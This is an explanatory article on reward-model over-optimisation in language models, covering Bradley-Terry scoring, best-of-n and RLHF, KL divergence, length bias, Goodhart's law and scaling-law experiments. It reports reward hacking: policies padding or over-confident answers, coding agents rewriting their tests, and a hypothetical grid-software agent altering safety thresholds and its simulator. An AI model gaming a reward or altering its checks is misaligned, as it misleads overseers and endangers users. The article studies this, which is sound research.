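# Over-optimisation of reward models and the limits of automated severity and priority scores

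## What a learned reward is and what it means to over-optimise it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another model, usually a language model. Developers train it on judgements from humans or another AI system, so that its score can replace new judgements that would be slow and expensive to collect for every answer. They then use the score to train the language model further, or to pick one answer out of several. This improves the answers up to a point, after which the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

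The policy is the model whose outputs developers train or select. The proxy score is the number they try to raise, which here is the reward model's score. True quality is what they want that number to measure, such as whether an answer is correct and useful to the person who asked. Nobody observes true quality in full. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between true quality and the proxy score the "proxy gap". They treat padded answers, flattery and fabricated reasoning as different ways for a policy to exploit the same gap.

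### From comparisons to a score

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives this as the reason developers collect comparisons instead. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

The usual way to turn a pile of such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that the chance of a rater picking one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

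P(rater picks A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the reward model gives 2.0 to a 200-word answer and 1.0 to an 80-word answer. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the longer answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. It would be 50% if the scores were equal and about 95% if the longer answer scored 3 points higher.

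Training infers the scores from the raters' choices. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked the 200-word answer, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picked the 80-word answer, the loss is 1.31, and the training step raises the short answer's score and lowers the long one's. The reward model itself is normally a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

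Only differences enter the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the rater's choice as well as 2 and 1. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that comparisons, however many there are, fix the reward only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt. Answers to two different prompts can therefore both score 2.0 without being equally good. They also note that preference data can fail to distinguish a feature that matters from one that merely accompanies quality, and length is a feature of the second kind. A long answer looks thorough, and Wang and colleagues observe that raters find complicated answers hard to judge.

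### Training on the score, or selecting with it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the cycle repeats on more prompts. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the quantity they maximise is

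average proxy score − β × KL(optimised policy ‖ starting policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the divergence defined below.

In best-of-n, the policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights. Developers can also go on to train the policy on the highest-scoring answers, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, though other writers use that name for best-of-n itself. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost in human preference.

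### KL divergence, or how far the policy has moved

The standard measure of how much a policy has been optimised is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Each output sampled from the optimised policy has a probability under that policy and a probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average, over many such outputs, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the optimised policy concentrates on outputs that were rare under the starting policy.

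For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking everything the starting policy might write by proxy score. Let u be the fraction of that distribution that a given answer scores above. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all n answers fall below u is u to the power n, so the density of the highest-scoring answer at u is n times u to the power n − 1. That density is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and averaging its logarithm gives the formula. The result is 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 4, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Each further nat therefore requires nearly three times as many samples.

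Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which much of the literature treats as exact, is only an upper bound on the true divergence. The bound is close when each possible output is so improbable that n draws will hardly ever contain the same one twice, but it can also be far off. Their counterexample is a policy with just two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Selection can at most make the good output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

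A second caution is that KL, though a reasonable measure of optimisation within one method, is a poor one for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward.

### Over-optimisation is a different failure from overfitting

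Over-optimisation means raising the proxy score past the point where true quality stops rising and begins to fall. The turning point is the amount of optimisation at which quality peaks. For example, a policy might start with 100-word answers that leave out needed explanation. Raters tend to pick fuller answers, which are also longer, so the reward model learns to score length more highly. Optimisation takes the policy to 200 words, which adds the missing explanation and helps readers. Further optimisation takes it to 600 words by adding restatements and caveats. The score keeps rising, but readers now have to search for the answer. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of rise and fall, using a large reward model in place of readers to judge quality. They also mention that very long answers where a short one would be preferable were a real problem in their other experiments.

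Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes the two by which measures diverge. In overfitting, performance on the training data diverges from performance on held-out data (data kept out of training and used only for checking), though both measure the same task. An over-optimised policy may still do well on new prompts by the proxy score. For example, it might write long, high-scoring answers to a thousand questions from outside its training set. Its ability to score well has generalised, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted.

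The usual check for overfitting will not detect this problem. A developer who tests the policy on new prompts but grades the answers with the same reward model may see nothing wrong.

Overfitting and over-optimisation overlap somewhat. Gao and colleagues remark that overfitting is a special case of optimising a proxy, namely the score on a finite sample. A reward model that has overfitted the comparisons it was trained on will also have more errors for the policy to exploit.

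### How much of the gain is length?

The best-known measurements come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). On WebGPT, one of its three datasets, which collects human preferences between long answers to open questions, RLHF increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (the word-pieces that language models read and write). Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared answers only within each bin. About 2% of the gain in proxy score came from improvement within bins, and the other 98% came from answers moving into longer bins. The within-bin share was 53% on a dataset of technical questions, so the effect varies considerably, though the starting answers there were already close to the length limit.

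They then replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length, and trained a policy on it. Simulated raters preferred this policy's answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model.

That result does not show that the raters simply preferred longer answers. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave longer answers than the length-only training did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time, so the training had changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive padding and so may push the policy towards more descriptive answers. The experiment shows a proxy score rising for a reason that has little to do with quality, which is how over-optimisation can start, but it does not show quality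 falling.

The problem also occurs in models released after 2023. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes RLHF on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, in which the average answer on a chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified training method kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement did not require longer answers. Language models that grade other models' outputs can also favour longer answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites GPT-4 as an example. It also cites a chat benchmark whose agreement with a public leaderboard rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after a correction for length.

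The bias can also favour concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. The weakest model did so 84% of the time when the correct answer was the wordy one and about 50% of the time when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct answer was the concise one. One of them scored 81% in that case and 56% when the correct answer was the wordy one.

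The obvious way to correct a reward that favours long answers is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on a small Llama model. Answers got shorter, but training shifted to a different flaw in the reward, and answers became more confident in tone. Accuracy dropped on open-ended factual questions and held steady on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

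### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general idea is older than language models. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in past statistics tends to collapse when someone tries to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the collapse into four kinds according to its cause.

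- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score. If random error varies as much as true quality does (and both follow a bell curve), an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better.
- Extremal: strong selection leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the link between score and quality. Longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, where none ran past 300 words, and worse at 2,000.
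- Causal: the score and the quality go together for some reason that raising the score does not touch. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so adding words without adding information lengthens the answer and leaves it no better.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims learns what the measure is and acts on it. The stock example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

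These kinds often occur together. Gao and colleagues thought the extremal kind caused most of the fall in quality in their experiments, and they did not consider the adversarial kind because models in 2022 were too weak for it. That reason is weaker now, as the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues includes coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

### Scores that people act on

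None of the four definitions requires a training algorithm. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the word "metric" for a measure that somebody uses to make decisions, and in their basic model a "regulator" accepts whatever scores above a threshold. Hospitals, content moderators and software security teams do something similar. A severity score measures how bad a case is, such as how ill a patient is, how harmful a reported post is, or how much damage an attacker could do through a software flaw. People use a priority score to decide which case to handle first. The two can differ, since a team may fix a minor flaw on a public website before a serious one on a computer that attackers can't reach.

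Both are proxy scores. The staff care about the harm they can prevent by looking at one case before another, which they cannot observe when they have to choose. Unlike training a policy, sorting a queue does not by itself change the cases being scored, but the person taking the next case still has only the score, and perhaps a quick look at the case, to go on.

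## Theory: when selecting on an imperfect score lowers true quality

If a score's errors are random and well behaved, the highest-scoring answer is still better than average, though its true quality is lower than its score. Selecting on the score lowers true quality only if the score has some other flaw, and theorists have proposed several.

### Random noise

Let X be an answer's true quality, and let the reward model's score be S = X + Z, where Z is a random error that is independent of X. Both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. To find the expected quality of an answer from its score, look for the number a that makes the remainder X − aS uncorrelated with S. The covariance of X and S is Var(X), because Z has nothing to do with X, and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z). That gives

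a = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

For normal variables like these, zero correlation implies independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score. The expected quality of an answer with score s is therefore a × s. The multiplier a, which statisticians call the shrinkage factor, is 1 for a perfect score, 0.5 if error and quality have equal variance, and 0.2 if the error variance is four times the quality variance.

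If both variances are 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers therefore has an expected score of about 4.58 and an expected quality of half that, 2.29. Selecting on true quality directly would give an expected quality of 3.24.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL by the best-of-n formula (nats) | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
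|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Quality rises in every row of the table, even though the gap between score and quality widens further down. More noise would make the rise smaller but could not reverse it, because the shrinkage factor is positive for any finite error variance. So if quality does fall, independent normal noise can't be the whole explanation.

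The noise model still describes part of what happens fairly well. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that a closely related model fits measurements on language models well. In that model, somebody chooses among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons. They used it to bound the achievable gain by the amount of preference data as well as by KL. The model assumes that very large errors are extremely rare and that the size and direction of errors are unrelated to quality.

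### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. Normal distributions have light tails.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the KL penalty in RLHF when proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy. They proved that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

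The proof gives a recipe for such a policy. Pick a high threshold t, and leave the starting policy alone except that answers scoring above t now appear with total probability c/t. Those answers add at least about (c/t) × t = c to the average score. If p(t) is the original chance of scoring above t, the KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t) / p(t))

With a heavy tail, −log p(t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to nothing as t rises.

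For example, let p(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy gives an extreme answer 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it gives one once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The average score rises by at least about 10 in both cases. With an exponential tail, p(t) = e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

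True quality hardly changes, as long as its distribution has a light tail, because the new policy nearly always produces the same text the old one would have. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although average quality stays about the same rather than falling. The result covers language models, in which each step appends a token and the score depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require error to be independent of quality.

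The result shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which may allow quality to improve. They think quality would probably not improve if developers held the divergence at a fixed target.

Something similar happens if a developer keeps only the answers that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold, though this version of the result does require the error to be independent of quality. If the errors have tails as light as a normal distribution's and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the surviving answers grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, a very high score nearly always comes from one very large error, and expected quality falls back to the average for all answers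 before selection. Independent error with a heavy enough tail can therefore make expected quality rise and then fall, but it can't push expected quality below that average, because a better answer needs a smaller error to clear a given threshold.

Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. The researchers then ran a search algorithm that edited a string token by token to raise the score Starling gave it. The best string it found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, yet would raise the average score by less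 than 0.03.

That is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general, since the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings and later reward models may differ. Developers can also rule the problem out by capping the score. Capping has a drawback when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

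### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed, independent error should not cause a decline in true quality, yet Gao and colleagues observed one. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because error depends on quality, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

It is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for any answer whose quality is more than 1 above or below average. For the middling answers in between, the score carries a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. If a developer keeps answers that score above 1, their average quality is 0.74. If the developer raises the threshold to 3, average quality drops to 0.34, because about 97% of the surviving answers are now middling ones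 with lucky errors. Still higher thresholds bring the average slowly up towards 1, the top of the middling band. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, apparently a slip, but their point stands, since independent error of this kind would have allowed unlimited improvement.)

Language models violate the independence assumption more clearly than any of the other assumptions so far. If a reward model overrates long or confident answers, its errors depend on features of the text, and training can push the policy towards those features. Kwa and colleagues say that more research is needed on why answers with high error have low quality.

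### Qualities that the score leaves out

Selecting on an imperfect score may lower true quality because raising the score uses up something that quality needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes, but there is a limit on how much of them all can be achieved at once. The proxy score depends on only some of these attributes.

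Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true quality is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy score is just revenue plus engagement quality.

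Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Optimisation raises revenue and engagement, the two attributes the proxy score counts, at the expense of the other two. The total peaks at 20 when all four are at 5, which gives a proxy score of 10. Further optimisation can raise the proxy score to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero. The total is then also 14.1, lower than the initial 16.

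Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two main conditions, this decline happens for every choice of proxy attributes and every optimisation method. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns or rising costs tend to ensure. Second, at least one attribute left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Noise and rare extreme answers play no part in the decline.

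The theorem also assumes that optimisation runs to completion, and developers of language models usually stop well before that. A reward model reads the whole answer, but its score may put no weight on whether a cited source supports a claim if raters could not check this. It is less clear that the attributes of an answer compete, because a model can often become both clearer and more accurate, even though space and the reader's patience are limited. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty led to more confident and less accurate answers. This looks as if accuracy was traded for confidence, though it does not establish that the two draw on a common resource.

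Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. If the system can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the designer can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement if the steps are small and the system wastes nothing. Both remedies require information about the omitted attributes, and the original problem arose because the proxy lacked that information.

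### A geometric account and a stopping rule

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the decline without assuming that the score omits anything. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function is a direction in the space of frequencies. The achievable policies form a solid with flat faces in that space. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two disagree, and when it is zero they rank all policies identically.

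A simple two-dimensional example with made-up numbers shows how true quality can start to fall as the proxy score rises. Suppose answers vary in how much information they contain and how assured they sound. The proxy score is information plus assurance, and true quality is information minus 0.2 times assurance. The policy's knowledge is limited, so information cannot exceed 1, while assurance can go up to 3. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the proxy score is to raise both equally. When both reach 1, the proxy score is 2 and true quality is 0.8. After that, only assurance can increase. When it reaches 3, the proxy score has risen to 4 and true quality has fallen to 0.4.

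The pace of improvement changes at the ceiling. Before it, each unit of distance adds 1.41 to the proxy score, and after it only 1. Karwowski and colleagues proved that steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, slows down in this way each time it meets a new boundary. They derived a stopping rule from this. Stop as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction

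where θ is an upper bound on the angle between proxy and true reward. In the example the true angle is about 56 degrees and the proxy's direction has length 1.41, so the threshold is about 1.18. The rule stops the policy exactly at the ceiling, where true quality peaks.

The rule requires knowing θ. If a developer believed that the angle was at most 40 degrees, the threshold would be 0.91, and the rule would let the policy continue until quality had halved. Too large a θ stops the policy too early. The rule is pessimistic whatever the value of θ, because it stops when any true reward within the permitted angle would begin to fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising.

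Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

For a language model, the rule is more useful as an explanation than as a procedure. Even in the small worlds, Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate the path of steepest ascent because computing it exactly was infeasible, and the space of possible texts is far larger. They suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of true reward where those are available. Collecting such judgements is the expense the reward model was meant to avoid, though a modest sample might be enough.

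### Is any proxy safe under unlimited optimisation?

A developer might hope to avoid this by choosing a crude but harmless proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. Either measure may still score two policies as equal when the other does not.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

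The two-room proxy also fails if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0, although it is worth twice as much to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the set of policies includes even a small region in which probabilities can vary freely, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. Considering only policies that already score nearly as well as possible doesn't help.

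For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for that result, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line.

The negative result applies to language models, because they assign probabilities to tokens and training adjusts those probabilities continuously. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference between them is trivial or training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show how far a given proxy can be optimised before true quality falls.

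### Proxies that work only near the starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) address that question with a weaker requirement, that the proxy correlate with true reward across what the starting policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also notes this. In one of their simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues use average speed as the proxy for a few autonomous cars that help regulate traffic. With ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Optimising for average speed led the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

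Laidlaw and colleagues count this as reward hacking because true reward ended up below the starting policy's. This criterion is stricter than the one for over-optimisation, because a policy can be well past the point where true reward starts to fall and still be better than the starting policy.

They proved a lower bound on the improvement. If r is the correlation under the starting policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

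true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Each output has a ratio, its probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and χ² is the average of that ratio over the optimised policy's outputs, minus 1. It penalises outputs that were very rare under the starting policy much more heavily than KL does.

The bound is valid but loose, as the noise model from the start of this section shows. With equal variances, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.71. For best-of-4, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.32, while the expected gain is 0.73. For best-of-16, it does not guarantee any gain, although the expected gain is 1.25.

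A chi-squared penalty does deal with the heavy-tail example. Moving the threshold there from 1,000 to a million cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million, so the penalty would be large enough to rule out that kind of policy.

The assumptions are easier to satisfy than those of the earlier theorems. Developers can estimate r by having people judge a sample of the starting policy's answers. The starting policy must give nonzero probability to anything the optimised policy produces, and language models normally give every token some probability. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, it is enough to compare the two policies' distributions over answers. For agents that act over many steps, a small change in behaviour can lead to very different situations, so the comparison must cover the situations reached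 as well as the actions taken.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread among the KL runs, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing chi-squared over KL.

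### How much a safe objective would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of a highly capable agent that fully optimises a fixed reward based on outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. By contrast, an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get any change to the code accepted.

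Marklund and colleagues proved a lower bound on how many bits of information about people's preferences the reward must contain to be safe. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer among all possible outcomes. The second is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome. This factor appears because circumstances may make any one good outcome unattainable, so the designer needs to specify a long list of alternatives. They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

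The size of the requirement depends heavily on those guesses. If the attainable chance is one in a million, the threshold for safety is 0.5, and the model's baseline for optimising an unrelated goal is 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The requirement becomes impractically large only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Reward models, however, are useful because they generalise from the answers that people have judged to new ones. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous for the coding agent, though they leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

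Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem about limited optimisation, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designer can convey, optimising some proxy to some degree does better than the best policy chosen without any information, provided that some of those uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem does not identify the right degree. Developers often train language models for a limited period and then freeze their weights before release, and Marklund and colleagues leave open the conditions under which such systems are safe.

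## Experiments in which a large model stands in for human judgement

The theories above give different reasons why true quality might fall as the proxy score rises. Testing them with human raters would require ratings at many levels of optimisation, from light to heavy, and enough at each level to detect small differences. Researchers usually avoid this expense by replacing the raters with a large reward model, whose output they call the gold score.

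Gao and colleagues were the first to measure over-optimisation carefully in this way. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher as the better one. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers kept 10% of them for checking and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. (They also tried two smaller proxies, which did little better than chance, and left them out.)

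They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and the standard deviation of the scores to 1, so a gain of 1 means a gold score one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

### Two formulas and their turning points

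The gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the curve if d, the square root of the KL divergence, is the measure of optimisation. Writing R for the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score rises at the start, and b measures how strongly optimisation reduces the gain later.

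The noise model from the previous section also leads to the square root. In the table there, the winner's expected quality is between 0.92 and 0.95 times d in every row, so it rises almost linearly with d. Independent noise can therefore account for a term like a × d, but it can't explain the second term.

The turning points follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope of ad − bd² is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at

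d = a / (2b)

where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope of ad − bd log d is a − b log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gain there is b times that d.

For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2 (illustrative values, not fitted ones), the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples.

| KL (nats) | d | Answers drawn (n) | Gain in gold score |
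|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 25 | 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

The whole gain is gone at 25 nats, but reaching that point would require drawing 200 billion answers to one prompt, which nobody will do. The curve is also flat near its peak. Drawing anywhere from 150 to 22,000 answers gives at least 96% of the maximum gain, so a developer who uses best-of-n with these constants doesn't need to find the peak exactly.

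Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each training step starts from where the last one ended. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain in its formula peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 (7.4 nats) and falls to zero at d = 7.39 (55 nats). Whatever the values of a and b, the gain returns to zero at four times the peak's KL in the best-of-n formula and at about 7.4 times in the reinforcement learning formula.

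Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it, since a flexible enough curve can fit almost any existing data.

The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. It extrapolated well from low to high KL, but the researchers picked it from several candidates after looking at the data. It can't be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but made the extrapolation substantially worse. The researchers also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although the score eventually rose roughly in proportion to d.

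The KL values for best-of-n come from the standard formula, which can overestimate the divergence when answers repeat. A bound by Beirami and colleagues shows by how much. If the winning answer to a prompt had a 1% chance under the starting policy, the true divergence for that prompt is at most about 4.6 nats, while the formula gives 10 for n = 60,000. This would matter for prompts with short answers, but it doesn't undermine the prediction, because log n would work almost as well for the horizontal axis.

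Gao and colleagues suggest that the amount by which the constant a falls short of the slope of the proxy score measures the loss to noise (the regressional kind of Goodhart's law), and that the constant b mostly reflects the proxy's failures on unfamiliar answers (the extremal kind). In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter doubted that these effects separate so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that some of the regressional part does separate cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

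### What moves the turning point

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every size, and only b fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have large effects because b appears in an exponent. In the illustration above, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

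More comparisons also helped, but only past a threshold of about 2,000, below which proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and after one pass through 2,000 comparisons the loss on held-out data was still 0.686. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684 and no improvement in gold score. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantially better gold score, so the improvement came from new comparisons rather than more training steps. The threshold wasn't much lower for larger proxies. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, and Gao and colleagues say it may be a quirk of their setup.

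They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, even if one is small and trained on plenty of data and the other is large and trained on little.

The size of the policy made little difference to over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially as both are small by current standards.

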